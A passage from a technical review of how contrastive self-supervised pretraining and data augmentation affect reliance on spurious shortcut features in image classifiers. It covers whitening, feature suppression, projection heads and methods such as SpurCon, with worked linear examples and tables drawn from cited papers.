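In the first row, source-only pretraining already gives $\phi_1$ a ratio of 1.24, nearly as high as the 1.35 from both domains, which complicates the claim that target data drives the amplification. Much of the shift in $\phi_1$ comes from the small scale of the invariant feature, so rescaling adds little noise to it.

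*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) analyses the role of scale without augmentation. It generalises the earlier two-direction example, showing that a maximum-margin classifier favours high-variance directions and that whitening removes this preference. In the paper's synthetic data, the shortcut has five times the scale of the invariant feature and agrees with the label for 90% of training examples. The paper's limiting formula, which covers cases with more noise coordinates than examples, implies that after whitening the classifier relies on the invariant feature about 46 times as much as on the shortcut, when each feature is measured in units of its own scale.

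That large preference comes from the 10% of examples where the shortcut is wrong. As agreement approaches 100%, the same formula gives the two features equal weight in those units. In the model of Garg and colleagues, the source data contains no examples where the shortcut is wrong, so they have to come from the unlabelled target inputs.

Their experiments with trained networks are consistent with the idea that pretraining on target data helps. On eight benchmarks, average target accuracy was 48.9% for the supervised baseline, 54.1% after contrastive pretraining on source images, and 62.5% after pretraining on both source and target images. Adding target images raised accuracy from 33.3% to 63.2% on VisDA, a benchmark of object images, but did not improve it on the shift from CIFAR-10 to the related CINIC dataset. The comparison does not isolate amplification, because the encoders were also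 trained further on labels and pretraining on both domains used more images.

### How many features does the encoder need?

Garg and colleagues varied the number of encoder outputs $k$ in Example 1 and measured the target accuracy of a source probe. Accuracy fell when $k$ was too small. Above a threshold, the representation fully captured the invariant direction, and adding more outputs did not lower accuracy. They relate this threshold to the five invariant coordinates.

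The theorem seems to require only two outputs, and two are enough in Example 1 under its assumption on $w^\star$, because $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ have higher eigenvalues than the other 23 directions, whose eigenvalues are 0.625 or 0.6. The simulations instead draw $w^\star$ at random, so augmentation disturbs the invariant coordinates by different amounts and the invariant direction spreads over several learned features. An encoder with few outputs can then lose part of that direction.

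Under the theorem's assumption, adding a second output in Example 1 lowers the source probe's amplification ratio from 1.35 with $\phi_1$ alone to 0.60 with both outputs. In the source, the shortcut contributes slightly more to $\phi_2$ than the invariant feature does, so a probe trained on source labels gives $\phi_2$ the wrong sign for the target and subtracts some of the invariant feature. Pretraining on the source alone would give a ratio of 1.24. For an encoder that keeps both outputs, pooling in the target improves the source probe only when $\sigma_{sp}^2$ exceeds about 2.3, more than twice its value in Example 1.

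The ranking of $\phi_2$ also changes as the parameters move toward the theorem's limit. With 100 shortcut coordinates instead of 20, and the other parameters adjusted as the theorem prescribes, $\gamma$ is about 0.22 and $\sigma_{sp}^2$ is 5. The ratios are then 1.32 and 45.6, close to the values the formulas give. But the eigenvalue of $\phi_2$ falls to 0.60, while the directions with neither feature have eigenvalues of 0.71 or 0.75. Although $\phi_2$ is the more strongly amplified feature, it now ranks last of 105, and an encoder with fewer than 105 outputs would discard it. Garg and colleagues describe $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ as the top two features, but their proof analyses the two directions separately and does not compare them with the rest.

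A trained encoder may not produce $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ as separate outputs. Rotating the outputs changes neither the loss nor the whitening constraint, so gradient descent could return any mixture of the two. *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training* (2026) notes the same symmetry in a related linear contrastive loss and analyses the matrix $A^\top A$, where $A$ is the encoder, because rotations leave that matrix unchanged. The individual ratios help explain the solution, but measuring them one output at a time in a trained network could be misleading. A maximum-margin probe on all the outputs avoids this problem because rotation does not affect its predictions.

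### How far do the assumptions hold?

In the model, each feature lies along a known linear direction, so a weighted sum of coordinates can measure it. This is not true of photographs. *Dynamics Over Landscape* (2025) reports that raw pixels are largely uninformative for comparing CIFAR-10 images, though they work on MNIST, a heavily preprocessed set of handwritten digits. A network trained on photographs has to construct the features before it can reweight them, and the theorem covers only the reweighting.

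Garg and colleagues report the same trends for a nonlinear encoder with one hidden layer of 500 units. Its inputs still came from the same model, so the invariant feature and the shortcut remained available as weighted sums. The experiment does not test whether the effect holds when the features are hard to find.

The theorem assumes unlimited unlabelled data, so its averages are exact. With finite data, the encoder depends on estimated matrices, and whitening gives a very large weight to any direction that appears to have almost no variance.

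Holstege and colleagues observed this problem when the number of noise coordinates was close to the number of training examples. Ordinary whitening inflated some of the noise coordinates, and the classifier then used them. They reduced the effect by adjusting the estimated variances before whitening. With 1,000 examples, the adjusted whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy on data where the shortcut was uninformative, as long as there were fewer noise coordinates than examples. With more noise coordinates, accuracy declined but stayed well above that of a classifier without whitening. Contrastive pretraining usually has many more unlabelled inputs than a probe has labelled ones, which should help, but the theorem does not give a sufficient number.

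In the target, the shortcut becomes pure noise, with each shortcut coordinate varying independently of the label and of every other shortcut coordinate. Real backgrounds are less independent. Grass in a target photograph still looks like grass, so its coordinates vary together, and cows may still stand on it more often than other animals do.

Suppose we change Example 1 so that the shortcut keeps its full strength in the target, with all 20 coordinates equal to $+1$ or all equal to $-1$, but matches the label only some of the time.

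| Target inputs where the shortcut matches the label | Ratio in $\phi_1$ | Size of ratio in $\phi_2$ | Eigenvalue of $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 16.1 | 0.86 |
| 75% | 0.99 | 11.3 | 0.77 |
| 95% | 1.19 | 9.3 | 0.42 |

Both ratios stay well above the 0.11 in the source data even when the coordinates move together, so amplification does not require independent noise. It also persists under partial correlation. But the eigenvalue of $\phi_2$ falls as the target becomes more like the source. At 95% agreement it is below 0.625, the eigenvalue of the four noise directions in the invariant block, so an encoder with only a few outputs would keep those directions and drop the feature that best separates the animal from its background.

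## How much depends on the choice of augmentations?

In the linear model, the choice of augmentation can outweigh every other factor. Random rescaling leaves the shortcut recognisable in every view, and in Example 1 it gives the leading learned feature an amplification ratio of 1.35. If one view in ten instead carried a shortcut taken from another input, the ratio would be about 16. Building such an augmentation requires knowing which part of the input is the shortcut. Methods that require less knowledge tend to give weaker protection.

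### Augmentations that fully vary the shortcut

If an augmentation always changes the background and never changes the animal, the background cannot help the encoder match two views. A theorem by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, makes this precise for nonlinear encoders. In their model, hidden variables generate each input through a function $f$. The variables fall into two groups: content $c$, which is identical in both views, and style $s$, which augmentation may change. The encoder $g$ minimises

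$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde x)\rVert^2 - H(g(x)),$$

where $\tilde x$ is an augmented view of $x$ and the entropy $H$ measures how widely the outputs spread. The theorem says that if $g$ has as many outputs as there are content variables, then at the minimum $g(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. The representation holds all the information about content and nothing further about style.

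The proof starts from an encoder that ignores style and spreads the content evenly over the output range. This encoder gives both views of an example the same output and has the highest possible entropy, so any other encoder that minimises the loss must match it on both agreement and entropy. Its output therefore can't depend on style, because some pairs of views would then disagree. It also keeps all the content, because a smooth function that spreads the content evenly over the range must be invertible.

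The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The function $f$ is smooth and invertible, so the hidden variables can be recovered from the input.
- Every combination of content and style has a positive probability density.
- Each style variable has some chance of changing, and when it changes it can move to any nearby value.
- Training reaches the global minimum with unlimited data.

The theorem does not require content and style to be independent. Grass can appear with most cows and still count as style, as long as the augmentation varies it and cows can also appear on other backgrounds. The theorem does not cover the source domain of Garg and colleagues, because the shortcut there always equals the label.

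Von Kügelgen and colleagues first checked the result on synthetic data with five content and five style variables. The learned representation predicted content almost perfectly in every setting, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of at least 0.98. For style, $R^2$ was 0.07 when all variables were independent and 0.80 when style depended on content. Content partly predicts any style that depends on it, so decoding a shortcut from a representation does not prove that the encoder measures the shortcut directly.

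They then rendered images of seven kinds of 3D object, varying the object's position, rotation and colour along with the lighting and background. They trained a SimCLR-type encoder with different augmentations and measured how well its eight outputs predicted each factor. The table shows a linear classifier's score for object class and $R^2$ for the other factors.

| Augmentation | Object class | Background colour | Spotlight position |
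|---|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

With small crops as the only augmentation, the background colour could be predicted perfectly from the encoder's features, but the object could be predicted no better than by guessing among seven classes. Adding colour distortion reversed this. The designer needs to know that colour is irrelevant to the task, but not which background colour each image has.

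Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that the combination isolates class as the only content. Their scores do not fully support that, since the position of the spotlight, which they drew independently of class, remained almost fully decodable. No augmentation in the table changes the object's class, so under the theorem the encoder should always keep it, but with image-level augmentations it did not always do so. When the researchers instead changed the hidden variables directly and rendered the object again, class was decodable with a score of 1.00 in all cases. They suggest that image-level augmentations introduce variation missing from their model, which the encoder may then encode instead of class.

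*Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Wen and Li, 2021) explains how an augmentation can remove a nuisance without anyone specifying where it is. Its inputs have the form $x = Mz + \xi$. The signal $z$ is sparse, so each input contains only a few of many possible features, and each feature is spread across many coordinates. The noise $\xi$ is dense, affecting every coordinate independently, and is much larger in total than the signal. The augmentation, RandomMask, randomly picks about half the coordinates for one view and keeps the rest for the other, so the two views never share a coordinate.

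The noise in one view is then independent of the noise in the other, while a feature spread over many coordinates still appears in both. Wen and Li call this feature decoupling. They prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained without augmentation, represents an input almost exactly as it would represent that input's noise alone. A linear probe cannot correct this, however much labelled data it has. With RandomMask, the same network learns the sparse features, and a probe can reach an error that approaches zero. Their evidence from real networks is visual. On CIFAR-10, networks trained without suitable augmentation responded densely to most images, while adding colour distortion gave sparser responses and better separated clusters.

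RandomMask protects against noise that varies independently between coordinates, but many shortcuts do not vary this way. If a feature has the same value in $m$ coordinates, the two masked views retain a fraction $1 - 1/m$ of its correlation. In the source half of Example 1, the shortcut fills 20 coordinates and retains 95% of its correlation, while the invariant feature fills five and retains 80%. In the target half, the shortcut coordinates are independent, so the shortcut retains none. Using RandomMask in the constrained objective of Garg and colleagues yields the same two learned features as random rescaling, because both augmentations disturb each coordinate separately and in proportion to its size. Masking disturbs the coordinates more strongly, which lowers the eigenvalues but leaves the features unchanged.

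### Augmentations that partly vary the shortcut

Most augmentations alter a shortcut in some views and leave it recognisable in others. We can extend Example 1 to see how much this partial variation helps. Suppose that, before the usual rescaling, we give each view some chance of receiving the whole shortcut block of another input from the pooled data in place of its own. This is like pasting an animal onto another photograph's background.

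| Views with a replaced shortcut | Ratio in $\phi_1$ | Eigenvalue of $\phi_2$ | Ratio of a source probe using both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 15.8 | 0.60 | 1.22 |
| 50% | 120 | 0.14 | 3.00 |
| 100% | no shortcut | 0 | 4.33 |

At a background replacement rate of only 10%, $\phi_1$ is almost purely invariant, and $\phi_2$ has fallen below the four noise directions in the invariant block, so an encoder with up to five outputs would drop it. An encoder that keeps both features does much worse, because whitening restores the shortcut to full variance and the source probe uses it even when every view has a replaced background. Von Kügelgen and colleagues saw a similar effect in their synthetic data, where an encoder with more outputs than content variables used the spare ones for style. A well-chosen augmentation therefore helps most when the encoder has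 too few outputs to keep every feature.

An augmentation aimed at a known shortcut is often called a targeted augmentation. One example is replacing the backgrounds of animal photos, which requires locating the animal in each image. Xiao and colleagues found that replacing backgrounds also helps classifiers trained on labels, so its success is not evidence for the amplification that Garg and colleagues describe.

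*ArCL* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to choose augmentations that suit the target domain. It bounds the error of a linear classifier by the contrastive loss, but the bound applies to the augmented training distribution, so it is useful for a target domain only if the augmented images resemble that domain. For example, if the training digits are grey and the target digits are red, randomly colouring the training digits makes them more like the target digits.

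They also show that a low average loss can hide large errors. In their example, an input has two independent standard normal coordinates, and the label depends only on whether the first is positive. Augmentation multiplies the second coordinate by a random factor $\theta$, also standard normal. Consider the encoder

$$f(x) = x_1 + \tfrac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{2}\, x_2 .$$

The average squared difference between its two views is $\varepsilon/2$, which can be arbitrarily small. The encoder's sign always gives the correct label in the domain where $\theta = 0$, but in the domain where $\theta = 2/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, the second coordinate contributes as much as the first and the error is 1/4. This second domain barely affects the average loss because such large factors are rare.

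With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, they would never occur in practice, because $\theta$ would have to be 20 standard deviations from zero. At a more realistic three standard deviations, the error is about 5%. The encoder in the example is also not the best one, because an encoder that ignored the second coordinate would have zero loss. The example proves that a small loss does not guarantee domain-invariant features, which is weaker than Zhao and colleagues' claim that contrastive learning fails to learn them.

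Their remedy replaces the average over augmentations with the worst case:

$$\mathcal{L}_{AR}(f) = \mathbb{E}_x \sup_{A, A'} \lVert f(A(x)) - f(A'(x)) \rVert^2 .$$

In the example, any weight on the second coordinate makes this loss infinite, so the encoder has to ignore that coordinate. Zhao and colleagues prove that a small worst-case loss limits how much a classifier's error can differ between any two augmentations. In training, they approximate the worst case by creating several views of each image and using the two whose representations are furthest apart as the positive pair. Their bound on how far this falls short of the true worst case shrinks slowly as views are added if the augmentations have many adjustable parameters. With ten parameters, halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many views.

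The worst-case method was tested on images that stack a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. In the pretraining data, a zero always accompanied a car and a one always accompanied a plane. A linear classifier was then trained and tested on images in which digits and photographs were paired at random and the photograph determined the label. Ordinary SimCLR reached 85.6% accuracy, and the worst-case method with six views reached 88.4%. Using six views but averaging over the pairs gave 85.8%, so the additional views alone do not explain the gain.

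The method is easy to apply because it uses no information about the shortcut, but the gain is under three points. The worst case covers only changes that the augmentations can make, and no crop or colour change turns a zero into a one. The classifier is also a target probe, because it learned from data in which the digit was uninformative. Its accuracy shows that the encoder kept more usable information about the photograph, but a source probe might still have relied on the digit.

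### Can augmentation be too strong?

Making augmentations stronger might seem a simple way to weaken any shortcut. One danger is dimensional collapse, in which the representation loses some of its directions while remaining varied in others. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, analyse how a linear encoder $W$ changes while it trains on a SimCLR-type loss with added noise as the augmentation. They show that

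$$\dot W = W X, \qquad X = \hat\Sigma_0 - \hat\Sigma_1,$$

where $\hat\Sigma_0$ is a weighted covariance of the differences between inputs and $\hat\Sigma_1$ is a weighted covariance of the differences between views of one input. If $X$ stays fixed, the encoder's weight along an eigenvector of $X$ grows exponentially when the eigenvalue is positive and decays to zero when it is negative. The encoder therefore loses directions in which augmentation causes more variation than the data do.

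In a simulation with 16 input coordinates, eight received noise of increasing variance. When the noise was strong enough, some of the encoder's singular values, which measure how strongly it responds in different directions, fell to zero. Exact whitening would prevent this because it gives every output a variance of one, however noisy its direction. The label does not enter the mathematics in either case. Replacing backgrounds pushes the background towards collapse, and cropping so tightly that the animal is usually missing does the same to the animal.

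Jing and colleagues found that collapse can also happen without strong augmentation. In a two-layer linear network, each direction grows at a rate that depends on its current strength, so weak directions fall far behind. The rate also depends on the difference between data variation and augmentation variation, whereas the whitened solution ranks directions by signal as a share of signal plus noise. Take a stable direction with signal 1 and noise 0.1, and a strong one with signal 4 and noise 1. The stable direction has the larger share, 0.91 against 0.80, but the strong one has the larger difference, 3 against 0.9. A network still in training could therefore favour a strong shortcut that the whitened solution would rank second.

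The theory covers linear networks, but Jing and colleagues also observed collapse in a standard SimCLR model trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs, where several of the 128 output dimensions had almost no variance. Those outputs come from the projection head, which is discarded after pretraining. When they compared models with and without a head, the encoder's representation collapsed only in the model without one. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) also reports collapse after the head but not before it. *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) links the amount of collapse in the head to the strength and number of augmentations. The head seems to protect the encoder from much of the collapse, so a source or target probe on the encoder may be affected less than the theory suggests.

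An augmentation can also destroy the invariant feature. When von Kügelgen and colleagues trained an encoder on rendered images with large crops, its outputs predicted the object's colour with an $R^2$ of 0.87. Adding colour distortion reduced this to 0.28. This loss harms tasks that depend on the object's colour, though not the task of naming the object. The researchers urge particular care in medical imaging, where a seemingly cosmetic change may remove diagnostic information.

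*Feature Dropout* (2022) argues that augmentations which sometimes destroy the label can still be useful. It points out that encoders do not become fully invariant to common augmentations such as brightness shifts, and that full invariance would make their representations useless. It also finds that contrastive learning succeeds with viewmaker networks, which learn to generate augmentations, even though their perturbations remove features that the label depends on. For a linear model, the paper proves that label-destroying augmentations help avoid learning one feature at the expense of others.

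In the linear model from the earlier sections, an augmentation that erases an independent feature from a fraction $p$ of views multiplies that feature's eigenvalue by $1-p$. Suppose the eigenvalues start at 0.95 for the grass and 0.90 for the cow, so an encoder with one output keeps only the grass. If cropping removes the grass from 20% of views and the cow from 10%, the eigenvalues become 0.76 and 0.81, and the encoder keeps the cow instead. This improves the representation even though one view in ten loses the information that identifies the label. Cropping that removed the cow more often than the grass would make the imbalance worse.

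A label-destroying augmentation helps if it removes the shortcut feature more often than the invariant feature. A practitioner who does not know the shortcut cannot directly check this without labels from the target domain.

### When augmentation leaves the shortcut intact

Many shortcuts remain visible after every standard augmentation. A chest tube in an X-ray, for example, can still be seen after a flip, a blur or a moderate crop. Under the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, such a shortcut counts as content, so the ideal encoder preserves it along with the disease. The theorem identifies content only up to an invertible function, so it does not determine which of the two is easier for a classifier to use. Any advantage for the invariant feature must then come from differences in how augmentation disturbs the two, as with random rescaling in Example 1.

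Another way to vary the shortcut within a positive pair is to use labels to pair two different images of the same class, one with the shortcut and one without. In *Correct-n-Contrast* (2022), Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues align images of the same class with different shortcut values, which they infer without annotations. In *SpurCon* (2026), Nadir, Levi and colleagues develop this approach for medical images, using some annotation and additional information about each image.

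They begin with a person who labels the shortcut in ten images for every combination of class and shortcut value, 40 images in the simplest case. A pretrained encoder represents these images, and every other training image receives the shortcut value whose average representation is closest to its own. Nadir and colleagues then train a small network on top of the frozen encoder with the loss

$$-\sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{3} \frac{\alpha_k}{|P_k(i)|} \sum_{p \in P_k(i)} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_a)/\tau)} .$$

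All the pairs in $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$ share a class. Those in $P_1$ come from the same patient but have different shortcut values, and they receive a weight $\alpha_1$ of 4. Pairs from the same patient with the same shortcut value receive a weight of 2, and pairs from different patients receive 1. The loss therefore pulls images together most strongly when they differ mainly in the shortcut.

Nadir and colleagues tested what the weights contribute using artificial images of shapes with one or two holes on striped or dotted backgrounds. The background matched the class in 95% of training images. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of class and background that the classifier handles worst. An ordinary supervised contrastive loss, which weights all same-class pairs equally, reached 61.2%. Raising only the weight of pairs with different backgrounds increased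 accuracy to 78.5%, and the full weighting reached 80.7%. All three versions used class labels, so most of the improvement came from emphasizing pairs with different backgrounds.

On Waterbirds, a standard test that shows water birds and land birds against water and land backgrounds, SpurCon used the bird's species in place of the patient. A plain linear classifier on the same frozen CLIP encoder had a worst-group accuracy of 58.1%. Giving more weight to rare combinations of bird and background raised it to 79.4%, and SpurCon reached 87.1%. The reweighted classifier is the fairest comparison because it uses the same encoder and knowledge of the groups. Contrastive Adapters, a related earlier method that also used CLIP, scored 77.7%, so contrasting images across inferred shortcut values does not always beat reweighting. On chest X-rays, where medical devices were the shortcut, SpurCon scored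 73.0%, only two points higher than the reweighted classifier.

The method also depends on reasonably accurate shortcut labels. On photographs of skin lesions, where the shortcut was a ruler in the image, SpurCon's accuracy was 65.0% and the reweighted classifier's was 58.6%. When Nadir and colleagues corrupted 20% of the expert's annotations, SpurCon's accuracy fell to 58.9%. When they corrupted 20% of the estimated labels instead, it fell to 54.7%, below the reweighted classifier.

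## When does contrastive pretraining favour the shortcut instead?

Contrastive pretraining can favour the shortcut when augmentation disturbs it less than the invariant feature, especially if the encoder has too few output dimensions to represent both. In the extreme case, called feature suppression, the encoder can match views using the shortcut alone, and the representation keeps no usable information about the invariant feature, so no linear probe can recover it.

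Most research on suppression uses "shortcut" more broadly, to mean any feature that makes views easy to match, whether or not it predicts a label. These experiments usually test whether the representation encodes a useful feature at all, not how heavily a source probe relies on it.

### Easy features that crowd out others

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built images with two competing features. In one dataset, they attached a random integer to each image, encoded as binary channels alongside the red, green and blue ones. Augmentation altered only the colour channels, so both views of an image carried the same integer. On CIFAR-10, adding fewer than 15 of these one-bit channels made the network ignore the picture completely. Changing the contrastive loss or the batch size did not prevent this. Lowering the temperature helped slightly but reduced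 accuracy on images without the added channels.

The constrained objective of Garg and colleagues may explain why so few bits are enough. If each bit is written as $+1$ or $-1$, the product of any non-empty subset of the bits is also $\pm 1$, averages zero, is uncorrelated with every other such product, and is identical in both views. A deep encoder can compute these products, and $n$ bits give $2^n - 1$ of them. Seven bits therefore give 127 possible outputs that satisfy the whitening constraint with zero loss, more than enough to fill the 64 outputs of the networks that Chen, Luo and Li trained on CIFAR-10. An image feature that augmentation changes even slightly would add loss, so the objective favours the products over it.

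They attribute this to batch size. The loss improves little once the representation can tell apart as many inputs as a batch contains, so each extra bit in the representation requires a batch about twice as large. Thirty bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

Each image in a second dataset contained two handwritten digits, one always 20 pixels wide and the other ranging from 20 to 80. The table shows how accurately a linear probe identified the small digits after pretraining.

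| Width of the other digit during pretraining | 20 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

SimCLR's accuracy on the larger digit stayed above 97% throughout. Random crops probably contribute to the imbalance, since two crops are more likely to share part of a large digit than part of a small one.

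Chen, Luo and Li also copied handwritten digits onto ImageNet photographs and varied how many distinct digit images they used. As the number rose, probes on SimCLR's representation became better at recognising the digits and much worse at recognising the photographs. Results for networks trained on ImageNet labels barely changed. A competing feature thus interferes more with contrastive learning when it distinguishes more inputs.

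These images are artificial, as Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge, and most of their tests used methods with explicit negatives. They also found that random bits suppressed other features in a preliminary test of BYOL, which uses no negatives. They expected the same of SwAV but did not test it. The bits harmed a variational autoencoder much less, because it learns by reconstructing its input and so has to encode the picture too.

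### Equal losses, different features

An encoder can suppress a feature even when training has minimised the loss. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) say that an encoder suppresses a feature if its outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes, and distinguishes the feature if different values give outputs that never overlap. They prove that, for any given feature, one encoder can suppress it and another can distinguish it while both reach the minimum loss.

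The proof assumes that the features are independent, that each is spread evenly over a sphere, and that there are unlimited negatives. With unlimited negatives, the loss is lowest when both members of each positive pair get the same output and the outputs are spread evenly over the sphere. An encoder that outputs only an object's colour can meet both conditions, and so can one that outputs only its shape.

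Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on artificial images that combined ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Choosing the encoder with the lowest loss could therefore mean choosing one that is worse at recognising objects.

Harder negatives shift this balance. A low temperature gives more weight to negatives that already resemble the input, and hard-negative sampling draws such negatives more often. Both changes made the encoder represent shape and texture better but colour worse. A second proposition from Robinson and colleagues helps explain this trade-off. If an input, its partner and all its negatives share a feature, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature. For instance, if every image in the comparison shows grass, grass cannot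 help identify the right partner.

That would be useful if grass were a known shortcut, because a practitioner could choose negatives with the same background. Ordinary hard-negative sampling uses no information about which feature is the shortcut. It selects images that the current encoder represents as similar, and the feature they share may be the animal.

Robinson and colleagues propose implicit feature modification, which is meant to add features without giving up existing ones. For each input, it moves the partner's representation away and the negatives' representations closer, which weakens the features that currently distinguish the partner from the negatives. The modified loss subtracts a constant $\varepsilon$ from the similarity to the partner and adds $\varepsilon$ to the similarity to each negative. This is equivalent to multiplying the number of negatives by $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$,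 or about 2.7 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.2. Training averages the modified loss with the ordinary one, so the encoder still benefits from the features it already has.

On the artificial images, the method improved colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. Gains on real images were smaller. Accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rose from 80.4% to at most 81.1%. In lung scans, the share of variance explained in one measure of lung function rose from 0.566 to 0.615. The probes were trained and tested on the same kind of data, so the results show that the representations became richer, but not that they rely less on a shortcut after a change of domain.

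### Small embeddings and simple solutions

If several encoders have the same loss, something other than the loss must determine which one training finds. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) attribute feature suppression to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to settle on simple solutions. They count an encoder as simple if its weights are small overall.

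Under the constrained objective, keeping weights small would favour a strong feature. Suppose that augmentation leaves two independent directions unchanged. Both then have an eigenvalue of 1, so the objective has the same value whichever one the encoder uses. But scaling a direction to unit variance requires a weight of one divided by its standard deviation. A shortcut with a standard deviation of 4 needs a weight of 0.25, while an invariant feature with a standard deviation of 0.5 needs a weight of 2. An encoder with a single output therefore has smaller weights if it uses the shortcut.

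In the linear model of Xue and colleagues, each image has a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not) and one of several background features. They rank the features by variance, along with a constant entry of 1. If the class feature is not among the top $p$ entries, where $p$ is the number of outputs, the solution with the smallest weights ignores it, although other solutions with the same loss encode it.

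For example, suppose the variances in ranked order are 1 and 1 for the subclass, 0.72 for each of two backgrounds, and 0.64 for the class. An encoder with four outputs drops the class, while one with five keeps everything. If the variance of each background were 0.60 instead, three outputs would be enough to keep the class.

Xue and colleagues also consider a case in which nearly every training image has its own background feature, and augmentation slightly perturbs the class feature but preserves the background. The solution with the smallest weights then does not represent the class feature, however many outputs it has. Avoiding suppression in their model therefore requires both enough outputs to reach the class feature in the ranking and augmentations that disrupt the irrelevant features.

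The experiments are consistent with the first requirement. On CIFAR-100 images with one random bit attached, widening the network raised accuracy on the 100 fine-grained classes from 11.7% to 38.5%. But a wider network has more capacity in every layer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of outputs. The role of simplicity bias is also partly conjecture. The linear simulations behaved as predicted, but researchers still disagree about whether gradient descent favours the smallest weights in problems of this type.

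Adding a supervised term to the loss raised accuracy on handwritten digits with random bits from 61.2% to 79.4%. The random bits did not predict the digit, so training on the labels could only favour the digit features. Training on source labels would protect less against a shortcut that predicts those labels.

### Flexible encoders can undo an augmentation

An augmentation can visibly alter a feature and still leave it recoverable by a neural network. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, demonstrate this with inputs whose coordinates are all $+1$ or $-1$. Only the first few coordinates determine the label. Augmentation multiplies all the others by one random factor between 0 and 1. This shrinks the irrelevant coordinates but preserves their signs, so an encoder that takes the sign of every coordinate recovers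 the original input from any view. The encoder can then achieve a low contrastive loss using the irrelevant coordinates alone.

| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, by construction | 4.939 | 100% |
| Spurious, by construction | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

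The linear encoder has the highest loss and the best accuracy of the three trained models, because it cannot compute signs and so cannot undo the augmentation. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, changed the two-layer network's accuracy by 15 points but barely changed its loss.

The model of Garg and colleagues has the same loophole. Their random rescaling preserves the sign of all 25 coordinates in Example 1, so a flexible encoder could still read the signs of the 20 shortcut coordinates. The larger feature would then no longer be penalised for its size. In their simulations, a network with one hidden layer still followed the linear trends, so training does not necessarily find this solution. However, the theorem does not rule it out for nonlinear encoders.

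Saunshi and colleagues prove that when views of different inputs never coincide, any guarantee based only on the augmentations and the loss value is uninformative. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) shows that an encoder of limited capacity recovers the groupings in the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that when the training pairs are not diverse enough, the objective cannot recover the structure behind the data from any number of examples unless the encoder is suitably constrained.

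Low encoder capacity can protect the invariant feature or suppress it, depending on which kind of capacity is limited. Limiting what the encoder can compute protected the feature in the example with signs, but limiting the number of outputs suppressed it in Xue and colleagues' model.

### What the projection head preserves

The loss acts on the output of the projection head, but a probe uses the encoder beneath it. Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, work out how the two differ in a two-layer linear network, with the second layer as the head. Each input feature $i$ has strength $\phi_i$, augmentation randomises its sign with probability $\alpha_i$, and every feature receives noise of variance $\sigma^2$. After training, the network keeps the features with the largest values of

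$$\beta_i = \frac{(1-\alpha_i)^2\phi_i^2}{\phi_i^2+\sigma^2},$$

which is again the share of variance that survives augmentation. After the head, each of these features has weight

$$\frac{(1-\alpha_i)\,\phi_i}{\phi_i^2+\sigma^2},$$

and before the head it has the square root of that weight.

In this model, discarding the head therefore replaces the amplification ratio with its square root. If the full network weights the shortcut nine times as heavily as the invariant feature, the encoder weights it only three times as heavily. The same reduction, from nine to three, applies when the invariant feature has the larger weight.

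A linear encoder and its head still keep the same features. Xue, Gan and colleagues prove that in a nonlinear network, a feature that augmentation completely destroys can disappear from the head's output but remain in the encoder's. The proof requires certain starting weights. Once the head stops responding to the feature, the loss no longer trains the encoder to remove it. Weight decay eventually removes it, but the small values in common use have little effect over a typical training run.

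They tested the idea by pasting handwritten digits onto CIFAR-10 images and using the representation to recognise the digits. Accuracy was 77.0% without a projection head and 97.3% with one. A fixed head that shrank successive outputs by increasing amounts also reached 97.3%, which supports the explanation based on unequal weights. The digit was the useful feature in this test, but the mechanism would preserve a shortcut in the same way. An augmentation that removes the background from the head's output may leave it in the encoder, where a source probe can detect it.

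### Pretraining on data with known shortcuts

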